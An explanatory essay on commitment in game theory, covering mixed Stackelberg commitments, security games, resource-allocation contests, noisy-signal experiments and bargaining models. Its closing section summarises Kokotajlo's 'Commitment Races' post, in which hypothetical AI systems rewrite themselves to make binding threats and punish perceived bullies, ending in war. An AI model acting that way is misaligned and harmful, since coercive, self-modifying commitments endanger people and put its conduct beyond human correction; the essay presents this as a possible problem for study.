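Low quality earns the seller 1 more than high quality, whether or not the buyer buys. Without a commitment, the buyer therefore expects low quality and doesn't buy, and each gets 1. If the seller commits to high quality, the buyer buys and each gets 2. The seller does even better by committing to provide high quality with probability slightly above 1/2. The buyer still buys, but expects just over 1, barely more than with no commitment, while the seller expects almost 5/2. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a game with the same payoffs for the leader and the same best replies for the follower.

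### The leadership theorem

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove the general result in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. Let a(x, j) be the leader's expected payoff when the leader plays the mixed strategy x and the follower plays the pure strategy j. Let L be the highest value of a(x, j) over all pairs in which j is a best reply to x.

Suppose each of the follower's pure strategies is the unique best reply to at least one commitment. Then the leader gets exactly L in every subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with commitment, and no Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment gives the leader more than L. Subgame perfection means that the follower would choose a best reply to any commitment, including those the leader doesn't make.

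The proof has four steps.

1. The leader cannot get more than L. Whatever x the leader commits to, the follower picks a best reply or randomises among several, and none of them gives the leader more than L.
2. Take a pair x*, j* that yields L. If j* is the only best reply to x*, the leader commits to x* and gets L.
3. If the follower has other best replies to x*, the leader can shift the commitment slightly. By assumption, there is a commitment z to which j* is the unique best reply. Let the leader follow x* with probability 1 − δ and z with probability δ. Against x*, j* is at least as good for the follower as any other reply, and against z it is strictly better. It is therefore the unique best reply to the mixture. The leader gets (1 − δ)L + δa(z, j*), which approaches L as δ shrinks. No equilibrium can give the leader less than L, because the leader could then do better with a small enough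 δ.
4. In a Nash equilibrium without commitment, the follower uses only best replies to the leader's strategy x. The leader's payoff is an average of a(x, j) over those replies, and none of these values exceeds L.

Inspecting "slightly more than one time in ten" is the shift in step 3. At exactly 1/10 the firm is indifferent between complying and not complying, and a little extra inspection makes it prefer to comply. In equilibrium the inspector commits to exactly 1/10 and the firm complies, because if the firm didn't comply at 1/10, the inspector would have no best commitment. For any rate above 1/10, a rate slightly closer to 1/10 would be better.

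The fourth step does not depend on the leader's strategy being a best reply. Only the follower has to best-respond to a commitment, whereas both players must do so in a Nash equilibrium, so the leader chooses from a larger set of strategy pairs.

The same reasoning covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. Each recommendation to the follower implies a probability for each of the leader's actions. If the leader committed to those probabilities, the follower's best reply would be the recommended action. The leader's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is an average of the payoffs from these commitments, so committing to the best of them is at least as good.

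*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018) shows that, except in games with special ties, if the leader's best commitment is a pure strategy, then that strategy and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. If the leader would rather have played another action against that reply, mixing in a little of it would raise the leader's payoff without changing the reply, so the pure commitment was not the best one. This is why the seller who commits to high quality gains by mixing in some low quality. When commitment can give the leader more than any Nash equilibrium does, the best commitment is therefore usually mixed.

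### When the follower is indifferent

If some reply is never the follower's unique best choice, the leader may be unable to induce it. Suppose a follower gets 5 whatever either player does, and chooses between an action that gives the leader 10 and one that gives the leader nothing. No commitment can give this follower a reason to prefer one action over the other, so the leader may get anything from 0 to 10, whether or not it commits.

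Von Stengel and Zamir show that in general the leader's equilibrium payoffs form an interval whose bottom is no lower than the worst Nash payoff and whose top is no lower than the best. But a leader who was getting 10 from this follower in a particular Nash equilibrium could still commit and end up with 0, without either player making a mistake. Leonardos and Melolidakis describe the bottom of the interval as the amount the leader can guarantee, which makes it the sensible figure for judging a commitment.

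The best commitment leaves the follower nearly indifferent, so it is also risky when the leader is unsure of the follower's payoffs. If cheating is worth 15 to the firm instead of 10, the firm will cheat unless the inspection rate is at least 1/7. An inspector committed to a rate just above 1/10 would then get about −9.6, far worse than the −2 of the original equilibrium. Inspecting 15% of the time would deter the firm and give the inspector −0.15 on average. A leader who is unsure of the follower's payoffs should normally inspect somewhat more often than the best estimate requires.

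### Showing a probability

The follower has to know the leader's probabilities but not the outcome of the randomising. If the firm could see each morning whether the inspector was coming, it would cheat on nine days out of ten, and the inspector would average −9.1. A seller who tossed a coin and then let the buyer see the quality would sell only when the quality was high, and would average 1.5. Conitzer points out that randomising over pure commitments can never beat the best pure commitment, because the follower replies to whichever one comes up.

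Probabilities are harder to display than actions, so a player who commits to them usually relies on reputation. Conitzer's *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) describes security games, in which a defender has to protect targets every day and an attacker can watch for a long time before acting. Since 2007, systems built on this model have scheduled airport protection, air marshals, port patrols, ticket inspections and anti-poaching patrols.

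The attacker has to watch long enough to learn the inspection rate. An attacker who watches for twenty days has a 12% chance of seeing no inspections, and one who sees none could easily conclude that cheating is safe. An inspector with no track record may therefore do better to commit to a higher rate at first.

### Pure commitments and announced forces

The theorem assumes that the leader can commit to any mixed strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Each player can secure an average of 0 by choosing at random, but a player who commits to heads loses 1 every time. Committing to even odds doesn't change that average. Likewise, the best mixed commitment in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, neither helps nor hurts the player who makes it. Conitzer mentions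 an exception for opponents who play badly. Against someone who always chooses scissors in rock-paper-scissors, a player does best by always choosing rock.

Military planners and companies often announce where part of their resources will go. A General Lotto game models the allocation of resources as a contest between two players who spread limited resources over several battlefields. The player who sends more to a battlefield gains its value, and the other loses the same amount. Both normally randomise, and they only have to stay within their budgets on average. If the stronger player has s units, the weaker has w, and the battlefields are worth V in total, the stronger player's equilibrium payoff is V(1 − w/s) and the weaker player's is the negative of that.

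*When showing your hand pays off* (Chandan, Paarporn and Marden, 2020) studies a game in which the weaker player begins by publicly committing some units to one battlefield. The stronger player can match them and take that battlefield, or give it up. The two players then fight over the remaining battlefields. The paper proves that the weaker player never gains from announcing such a commitment.

The reason is that the stronger player can always match. If the battlefield is worth v, matching gives the stronger player

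v + (V − v)(1 − (w − t)/(s − t)).

Taking the same number of units from both sides reduces the weaker side by a larger proportion, so (w − t)/(s − t) is no larger than w/s. The stronger player's payoff is therefore at least V(1 − w/s) + v × w/s, which is more than before.

For example, suppose the stronger player has 10 units, the weaker player has 6, and there are five battlefields worth 1 each. Without an announcement, the weaker player gets −2. If the weaker player announces 2 units on one battlefield, the stronger player wins it by matching those 2 units, and then has 8 units for the other four battlefields against the weaker player's 4. The weaker player ends up with −3.

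*Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a stronger player can gain from an announcement. Suppose a player with 10 units announces that it will put just over 6 on one battlefield, which an opponent with 6 cannot match. The announcer wins that battlefield but has only 4 units left for the others. If all the battlefields together are worth 10 and this one is worth 8, the announcer's payoff rises from 4 to about 7.3. If it is worth 5, the payoff falls to about 3.3. The announcement raises the payoff only when this battlefield is worth more than 5.5, or 55% of the total value.

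Weaker players can sometimes gain too. When the two sides value the battlefields differently, an announcement can persuade the opponent to give up one that it cares little about. In an example with two battlefields, Paarporn and colleagues find improvements of up to 20% over the second-best equilibrium, though usually only about 1% over the best. An announcement therefore mainly protects against ending up in a bad equilibrium. Chandan and colleagues describe an adversary who fights two separate opponents. An announcement by one of them can sometimes lead the adversary to send more of its forces against the other.

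### A third player

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), an earlier version of the work, already reports that the leader's advantage disappears with three or more players. The followers then respond to one another as well as to the leader, and a commitment can help them coordinate.

Suppose a smuggler takes either the north road or the south road, and two patrols each choose a road to watch. If both patrols choose the smuggler's road, they catch the smuggler, who loses 5, and each patrol gains 5. Otherwise everyone gets 0.

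When all three choose at once, there is an equilibrium in which everyone picks a road at random. The patrols catch the smuggler one time in four, so the smuggler loses 5/4 on average. In the other equilibria, the smuggler takes one road while both patrols watch the other, and neither patrol can catch the smuggler by moving alone. It is not an equilibrium for both patrols to watch the smuggler's road, because the smuggler would switch to the other. The smuggler's worst equilibrium payoff is therefore −5/4.

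If the smuggler commits to choosing either road with equal probability, the patrols no longer have to worry about a switch. Both can watch the north road and catch the smuggler half the time. This is an equilibrium, since a patrol that left the north road would never catch anyone. The smuggler then loses 5/2 on average. Any other mixture makes one road likelier, and the patrols can do even better by watching that one. Committing therefore lowers the smuggler's worst equilibrium payoff from −5/4 to −5/2.

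The best payoff is still 0, since the patrols might get stuck on the wrong road. Committing is a mistake if the patrols cannot confer but would both settle on the same road once the smuggler could no longer switch. If they share a private radio, they can use a coin toss to choose one road for both to watch. The smuggler then loses 5/2 on average even without committing, so committing to even odds makes things no worse.

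### When the follower gains more

The theorem compares the leader's payoff with its payoff without commitment, so it doesn't imply that leading is better than following. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 4 − p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A firm's best reply to r is (4 + r)/2. If the firms set prices simultaneously, both charge 4, sell 4 units and earn 16.

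If one firm commits first, its best price is 6, and the other responds with 5. The leader sells 3 units and earns 18, while the follower sells 5 and earns 25. Both earn more than when neither commits, because the leader's high price lets the follower raise its own. But the follower undercuts the leader, so it gains 9 while the leader gains only 2. Each firm should therefore be willing to commit if the other won't, but would prefer that the other commit.

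The traveller's dilemma shows a similar pattern with a much larger gain. In a common version, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for a lost suitcase. The airline pays both the lower claim, then adds $2 for whoever made it and deducts $2 from the other. Each traveller is tempted to undercut the other by $1, and the only Nash equilibrium has both claiming $2. A traveller who commits to claiming $100 can expect the other to claim $99, which gives the leader $97 and the follower $101. Leonardos and Melolidakis work out the best mixed commitment and find it close to both the best joint outcome and how people play in experiments.

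Followers can also lose from the leader's commitment. The inspected firm gets 0 either way, but when firms compete on quantity, as in the experiment below, a leader that expands output usually reduces the follower's profit. A follower who would lose has reason to avoid seeing the commitment, or to make it hard for the leader to act first.

### How large the gain is

*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) defines measures of the benefit of a pure commitment, the benefit of a mixed one, and how much more the mixed one yields. If we express these as ratios, a pure commitment doubles the seller's payoff in the quality game and a mixed one multiplies it by 2.5, so the mixed commitment yields 1.25 times as much as the pure one. The paper studies how large these measures can get in various classes of games and what they average in games with random payoffs.

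Conitzer asks a related question about partial commitment, where the follower can tell some of the leader's actions apart but not others. For example, a defender with visible guards and hidden cameras might build a reputation for how often the guards are on duty but not for how often the cameras are running. In the next game, the leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

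| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

With no visibility, the leader plays a, the follower plays B, and the leader gets 2. With full visibility, the leader commits to a and b with equal probability, the follower plays A, and the leader gets 6.5. In a third case, the follower can tell only whether the leader chose from the pair a and b or from the pair c and d. The leader can no longer credibly promise b, because the follower can't distinguish it from a, which always gives the leader more. The leader's best option is then to play a and d with equal probability. The follower splits evenly between A and B, and the leader gets 3.5.

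Conitzer also generated games with random payoffs, 1,000 for each combination of game size and number of groups of leader actions the follower could tell apart. These ranged from one group containing every action (no commitment) to a separate group for each action (full commitment). Most of the leader's gain came from going from one group to two. The games allowed a trusted mediator to send recommendations, which makes them easier to solve and never hurts the leader.

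Some cases are far from the average. Suppose a host and a guest each pick one of ten rooms at a party. The guest wants to avoid the host, and gets 1 for picking a different room, 0 for picking the same one and 0.95 for staying at home. The host gets 1 for meeting the guest, 0.9 if the guest comes but picks another room, and 0 if the guest stays away. If the guest can't see any commitment by the host, the host will try to guess the guest's room, and can succeed at least one time in ten. Coming is then worth at most 0.9 to the guest, who stays at home. If the host can credibly rule out even one room, the guest comes and goes there, so this small commitment raises the host's payoff from 0 to 0.9.

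In the opposite case, commitment works only if it is fully visible. Suppose a guard can cover one of ten doors at a time. A thief gets 0.55 for trying an unguarded door, 0 for a guarded one and 0.5 for staying away. If the guard commits to covering each door equally often, a break-in is worth 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 on average, so the thief stays away. But if the thief can't tell from outside which of two doors the guard is covering, and the guard slightly prefers one of them, the guard will never cover the other and the thief will break in there.

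Random games give a reasonable first guess for someone who knows little about the situation. Anyone who can write down the payoffs should analyze the actual game, since real conflicts are rarely random and the visibility needed can lie at either extreme.

### Blurred commitments

In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that even slight doubt about what the leader has done can make a commitment worthless. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested this argument in the laboratory with the game below, a simplified model of two firms choosing quantities. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first. The descriptive labels are added here.

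| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Holding back earns the leader 1.60 more than expanding, whatever the follower does. If the follower cannot see the leader's choice, the leader holds back, the follower stands firm, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the choice perfectly, the leader expands, the follower yields, and the leader gets 4.80.

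Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. If the leader always expanded in equilibrium, the follower would know this, dismiss any signal of holding back as an error, and yield regardless. But the leader could then hold back and collect 6.40, so no such equilibrium exists. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader holds back and the follower stands firm whatever the signal. Bagwell proved more generally that, as long as the follower always has a single best reply, the pure-strategy equilibria with a noisy signal are exactly those of the game in which neither player sees the other's move.

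This is consistent with the leadership theorem, which applies when the follower sees the commitment exactly. But it suggests that the theorem might have little practical use, since real observation is never exact.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that Bagwell had no good reason to consider only pure strategies. They showed that, under certain regularity conditions, a game with a noisy signal also has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches the full-commitment outcome as the noise disappears. In this game, with 1% noise, the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower yields after a signal of expansion. A signal of holding back is equally likely to be true or false, because the leader holds back as rarely as the signal is wrong. After that signal, the follower is therefore indifferent between yielding and not yielding, and yields 49% of the time. The leader gets about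 4.78, almost the whole value of the commitment, and still gets 4.60 with 10% noise.

The leader's occasional lapses, or any other source of error, give the follower a reason to take the signal seriously. Suppose the leader means to expand but sometimes holds back by accident. In this game, the follower should believe a signal of holding back whenever such accidents are more common than false signals. With accidents at 5% and false signals at 1%, a signal of holding back is right about 84% of the time. The follower then acts on the signal, which gives the leader good reason to expand.

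The game has another mixed equilibrium in which the leader nearly always holds back and gets little more than 3.20. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players select among equilibria favours the one the leader prefers, but which one people actually play remains partly an empirical question.

### Paying to look

A related problem arises when the follower can see the commitment perfectly but must give up some payoff to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small loss of this kind leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower could see nothing.

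In the example of the two firms setting prices, the leader has exactly one best price whatever the follower's plan for looking, so it has no reason to randomise. The follower can work out that price and gains nothing by paying to see it. But if the follower doesn't look, the leader's price can't influence the follower's. Both firms then charge 4 and earn 16, whereas with free looking the leader would earn 18 and the follower 25. The leader should therefore be willing to spend up to 2 to make looking free.

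With only two actions, a commitment can still work when looking has a cost. If looking costs 0.16 in the quantity game above, then in one equilibrium the leader expands 90% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise yields without looking. The leader gets 4.80 by expanding. Holding back brings 3.20 if the follower looks and 6.40 if not, which also averages 4.80. Looking gains the follower 1.60 when the leader holds back, which happens 10% of the time, so the average gain is 0.16, equal to the cost.

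*The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational, so that they sometimes make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. The explanation is probably the same as for the accidental lapses. A follower who can't be sure what the leader has done can gain by looking.

### The laboratory test

Huck and Müller ran their experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. In the three main sessions of 40 students each, 120 economics students played the game for money. Half were leaders throughout and half were followers. They played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The instructions labelled the actions only with letters.

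In one session, the followers saw the leaders' choices. In the others, they saw a signal of the choice that was wrong 1% or 10% of the time. Each leader sealed a choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or false signal on the outside. The followers replied before opening the envelope. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with 10% noise.

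The average earnings in the table follow from the frequencies that Huck and Müller report.

| Chance of a false signal | Leaders expanding, first round | Leaders expanding, last round | Average earned by expanding | Average earned by holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
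| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

When the signal had a 10% chance of error, most leaders held back at first, as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts. They then learned that followers acted as if the signal were accurate. In the sessions with noise, followers who saw a signal of expansion stood firm in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would always have stood firm. Expanding earned more on average than holding back in every session, and by the last round most leaders were expanding.

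Oddly, leaders took advantage of moving first more often when there was a 1% chance that followers would see the wrong move than when followers always saw the right one. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, since the game without noise was so simple that some students seemed to change their choices for variety. A few followers also gave up money to punish leaders who expanded.

The experiment is strong evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players in a game like this one, but weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium. The final rounds are consistent with leaders expanding 99% or 90% of the time, but there were only 20 and 11 leaders, and very few followers received a signal that the leader had held back. Followers who believed what they read on the envelope would have produced much the same results. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000),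 also reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

In the first round of the two sessions with 10% noise, however, only 10 of 31 leaders committed. A leader who gets only one chance, against a follower new to the situation, is in a position more like that first round than the last. Huck and Müller also expected that with a wider range of actions, play might settle between full commitment and none. Most real commitments, such as a price, a budget or a production target, have such a range.

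## When both sides can commit

The leadership theorem assumes that one player commits and the other responds. Often either player could commit, and each must decide whether to do so before seeing the other's choice.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each. If neither driver has committed, they reach an agreement and get 0 each. A driver can commit to going straight by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

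If the other driver is still free and sees the wheel go, the commitment wins, because swerving is the best reply to a car that cannot turn. But suppose each driver must decide whether to commit before the cars are in sight of each other, and the rival has already committed with probability q. Committing is then worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q.

If q is the chance that the rival has committed, staying free is worth −q, because a free driver loses 1 by swerving for a committed rival and gets 0 by settling with a free one. Committing is worth 1 − 11q, so it is better than staying free only if q is below 1/10. If q is 5%, committing is worth 0.45 and staying free is worth −0.05. If q is 30%, committing is worth −2.3 and staying free is worth −0.3.

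In two lopsided equilibria, one driver always commits and the other never does. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits with probability 1/10 and has an expected payoff of −1/10, and they crash one time in a hundred. Both would get 0 if their steering wheels couldn't be removed, so adding a commitment stage can leave everyone worse off.

A worse crash makes this equilibrium less harmful. If the payoff from crashing is −100 instead of −10, each driver commits only one time in a hundred and has an expected payoff of −1/100. But this requires each driver to estimate correctly how likely the other is to commit. If the crash payoff is −10, a driver who puts q at 5% when it is really 30% will commit and lose heavily on average.

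### Who gets to lead

The leadership theorem applies to each driver separately. Whichever one leads gets 1, which is as good as any equilibrium without commitment. But they cannot both lead, and the theorem does not determine which one will. Models of endogenous timing address that question by letting the players choose when to move.

In the simplest version, two firms each announce whether they will move early or late. If they pick different times, the early firm leads. If they pick the same time, neither sees the other's move before choosing its own. The table applies this to the price-setting firms from the last section and to two firms that choose quantities. The quantity-setting firms have no costs, and their product sells for 12 minus their total output.

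| A firm's profit if it | Firms set prices | Firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | 18 | 18 |
| Follows | 25 | 9 |
| Moves at the same time as its rival | 16 | 16 |

The price-setters end up with a leader, but each would rather follow, so they are more likely to wait for each other than to race. Schelling (1956) remarked in *An Essay on Bargaining* that small firms may evade price leadership and leave it to the large one. For the quantity-setters, moving early is better whatever the rival does. Both therefore move early, so neither leads, and each earns 16, the same as if leading were impossible.

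This tie is harmless because each firm knows that its rival is moving at the same time. A firm that commits to an output without knowing whether its rival is also committing is more like a driver in Chicken. A leader's best output is 6, but if both firms commit to 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

In 1999 Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens studied firms that could either commit to a quantity or wait. They found that committing was riskier for the firm with higher costs, and concluded that the low-cost firm would lead. The same reasoning applies to Chicken. If one driver has a sturdy truck and loses only 4 in a crash, that driver does better by committing as long as the chance that the rival has committed is below 1/4. For the driver of the ordinary car the limit is still 1/10, so the truck driver is more likely to lead.

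In Guillermo Caruana and Liran Einav's 2008 model, players can change their minds as often as they like, but each change carries a penalty. With two players and two actions, the game has a single equilibrium, which doesn't depend on the order of moves. Who ends up committed depends on the payoffs and the size of each side's penalty.

Without differences of this kind, theory often leaves the question open. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) cites *Bilateral Commitment* among work showing that if commitments are certain, free and permanent, every equilibrium of the original game remains a possible outcome once both sides can commit. In Chicken, this means either driver could still win. Experiments give little evidence that leaders emerge on their own. In 2002, Huck, Müller and Hans-Theo Normann tested a two-firm quantity game of this type. Players seldom settled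 into the roles of leader and follower, and often produced the same quantities as if they had moved simultaneously.

### Offers that cross in the post

Schelling's essay gave the classic account of commitment in bargaining. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding. If each side knows the other's limit, the first to make a firm offer wins.

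If the buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. If the two prices are incompatible, there is no sale. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $16,000 and the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so there is $4,000 to divide. Each side can send a letter claiming $3,000 of it, and if neither does, they split it evenly. If the other side has sent a letter with probability q, sending one is worth 3,000(1 − q) and waiting is worth 1,000q + 2,000(1 − q). Sending is better whenever q is below one half. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side sends a letter half the time, the sale falls through one time in four, and each expects $1,500 instead of $2,000.

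The temptation to commit is much stronger here than in Chicken because a failed sale is far less harmful than a crash. It also grows with the size of the claim. Committing to claim a share z of the surplus, where z is more than half, is worthwhile as long as q is below 2z − 1. Someone who faces a claim to the whole surplus would get nothing by accepting it, so they lose nothing by making the same claim.

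Schelling noted that the advantage may go to a party known to be unreachable, since news of the other side's commitment can't deter them. He also pointed out two weaknesses in commitments such as the buyer's bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and the buyer gives up flexibility for nothing if the seller doesn't see or understand the commitment.

### Commitments that may not hold

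Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned Schelling's account into a formal model, which Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates more simply. Two bargainers announce demands for shares of a pie worth 1. If the demands are compatible, each gets their demand and half of anything left over. If not, each privately learns their cost of backing down. With probability q the cost is more than the whole pie, so backing down is never worthwhile, and otherwise it is zero. Each then sticks to their demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing. If both accept, each gets the share the other offered and they split the remainder.

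Dutta shows that for any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the bargainers disagree with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium has some risk of disagreement.

To see why, suppose q is 1/4 and both bargainers plan to demand half. One considers demanding just under 0.7 instead, which is low enough that the other would still rather give way if free to do so.

- If the greedier bargainer turns out to be stuck, they get 0.7 when the other is free and nothing when the other is stuck too.
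- If they turn out to be free, they give way, and get 0.6 when the other does the same and 0.5 when the other is stuck.

The average is about 0.56, so a plan to split the pie evenly does not last. In the equilibrium Dutta describes, both sides demand 0.625. They lose the pie one time in sixteen, and each expects about 0.47. When q is above one half, neither side gains by demanding more than half in this way, because the other is too likely to be stuck with its own demand.

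Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, as Dutta describes it, an attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever the size of the demand, and both sides end up demanding the entire pie. A simplified version shows why. Each side either waits or tries to commit to demanding the whole pie, and an attempt succeeds 90% of the time. If only one side is committed, it gets the whole pie. If neither is, they split it, and if both are, they get nothing.

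| | Other side waits | Other side tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Try to commit | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Trying to commit dominates waiting because it gives a side more whatever its opponent chooses. Both sides therefore try, 81% of negotiations fail, and each side expects 0.095 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both waited. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises because commitments have a small chance of failing. If they never failed, a side facing a claim to everything would get nothing whether it committed or not, so even a tiny cost of committing would make it better not to commit. In that case, Ellingsen and Miettinen found three possible outcomes: one side takes the whole pie, the other side does, or there is a high probability of conflict.

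The result depends on the assumption that an extravagant demand is as likely to hold as a modest one. Dutta drops it by letting the cost of backing down range from zero to more than the pie, and by letting both sides learn the costs, with a little error, after they make their demands. Suppose one side demands 0.8, the other demands 0.6, and backing down costs either of them 0.3. If the first side backs down, it gets the 0.4 that the other's demand leaves, for a net gain of 0.1. The second side would get only 0.2 by backing down, which is less than the cost, so it stands firm and the first side, which demanded more, backs down.

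Each bargainer therefore wants to demand a little less than the other, until the demands fit together. In Dutta's model, disagreement disappears if both sides face the same cost and don't randomise their demands, or if their costs are separate and high ones are likely enough. Anyone planning to commit in a negotiation should consider what their demand leaves the other side, since a party offered very little has little reason to give way.

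Commitments that rarely hold do much less damage. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, each side's commitment binds with only a small probability. Both sides still try to commit, but to demands that are only slightly incompatible, and they nearly always compromise. The side whose commitments are more likely to bind gets more. Tatur's example is the Greek debt negotiation of 2015, in which Alexis Tsipras, the prime minister, ruled out any retreat on pensions and labour law. Two months later he signed an agreement that included pension cuts and labour market liberalisation.

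The outcome also depends on when the parties can commit and how long their commitments last. When commitments lapse at random and can be renewed, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, find that the parties begin with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the agreement. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea let two sides who take turns making offers commit again, at a small cost, before each round. Making the first offer, usually an advantage, then becomes a disadvantage. If the amount being divided shrinks by a tenth with each round of delay, the first proposer's share falls from about 53% without commitment to about 47% with it.

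*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* shows that when more than two parties bargain and everyone must agree, a wasteful equilibrium always exists. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much.

### What bargainers do in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena divide €12 in pairs. The proposer made a single offer, and if the responder rejected it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, neither player could commit beforehand. In another, only the responder could commit to a minimum share, and in a third, both could do so at the same time. Commitments were free and irrevocable. The students played sixteen rounds, with a new partner each round.

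When both sides could commit, the proposer in theory had a good reason not to, because an uncommitted proposer could see the responder's minimum and match it. A responder who expected this should have claimed €10. But by the last rounds, nearly everyone in both roles committed to €5 or €6, and incompatible commitments had almost disappeared. By then, agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the version without commitment. Responders earned about €2.40 more, and proposers earned no less.

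This is encouraging for people who can commit reliably and have an obvious fair division to aim for. It doesn't test Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction, which concerns commitments that can fail. The students also needed practice, losing more money to failed agreements in early rounds. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain the pattern.

Other experiments are less reassuring. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew about the proposer's commitment, so the risk of deadlock did not seem to restrain them. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews a series of experiments from around 1980 in which Alvin Roth and colleagues asked pairs to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline. One player's tickets could win $5 and the other's $20.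 Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree and got nothing, although both players knew what divisions were possible.

Players most often failed to agree when they knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, or were unsure what the other knew. Dividing the tickets equally gives each player 50, but equalizing expected winnings gives 80 to the player with the $5 prize and 20 to the other. Two people who each insist on a fair share can therefore fail to agree because they have different standards of fairness.

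### The race to commit before thinking

*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, applies the logic of Chicken to consequentialist agents that can study one another and rewrite themselves. In the post, a consequentialist is an agent that chooses only by expected consequences and ignores how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless it is worried enough about its reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

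An agent is "first" here if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace, so this order can differ from clock time. An agent built a century after its rival can still be first if the rival works out what that agent will do before settling on its own policy. The agent in "agent simulates predictor" lost its million in a similar way, by finding out what the predictor had done before committing.

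Thinking about other agents can reveal what they have committed to, so agents are under pressure to commit before thinking. Suppose a driver in Chicken can commit now, or spend an hour checking on the rival and commit only if the rival is still free. The rival would notice the driver's commitment at once. If there is a 2% chance that the rival has already committed and a 20% chance that it will have done so by the end of the hour, committing now is worth 1 − 11 × 0.02 = 0.78, while checking first is worth 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60. If the chance that the rival has already committed is 5%, committing now is worth only 0.45, so checking is better. An agent has less time to check when its rival is likely to commit quickly.

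Hasty commitments may be bad. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

These standards can produce different splits. For example, two parties are to divide $100, but the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could have got, which is $66.67 for the first and $33.33 for the second. If each party adopts the standard that favours it, their claims add up to $116.67, and each regards the other as a bully.

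Kokotajlo answers several objections, one of which is that clever agents would see such a disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that they might, but each still gains by committing early, when it knows less than it later will, even though all of them would benefit if everyone waited. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that people can't easily make themselves carry them out, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code, and that costly fights do happen among people, especially where there is no government. A third objection is that an agent so easily rushed into committing would fall for other bad arguments and be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

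The post presents all this only as a possible problem. Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

### Whether there is a deadline

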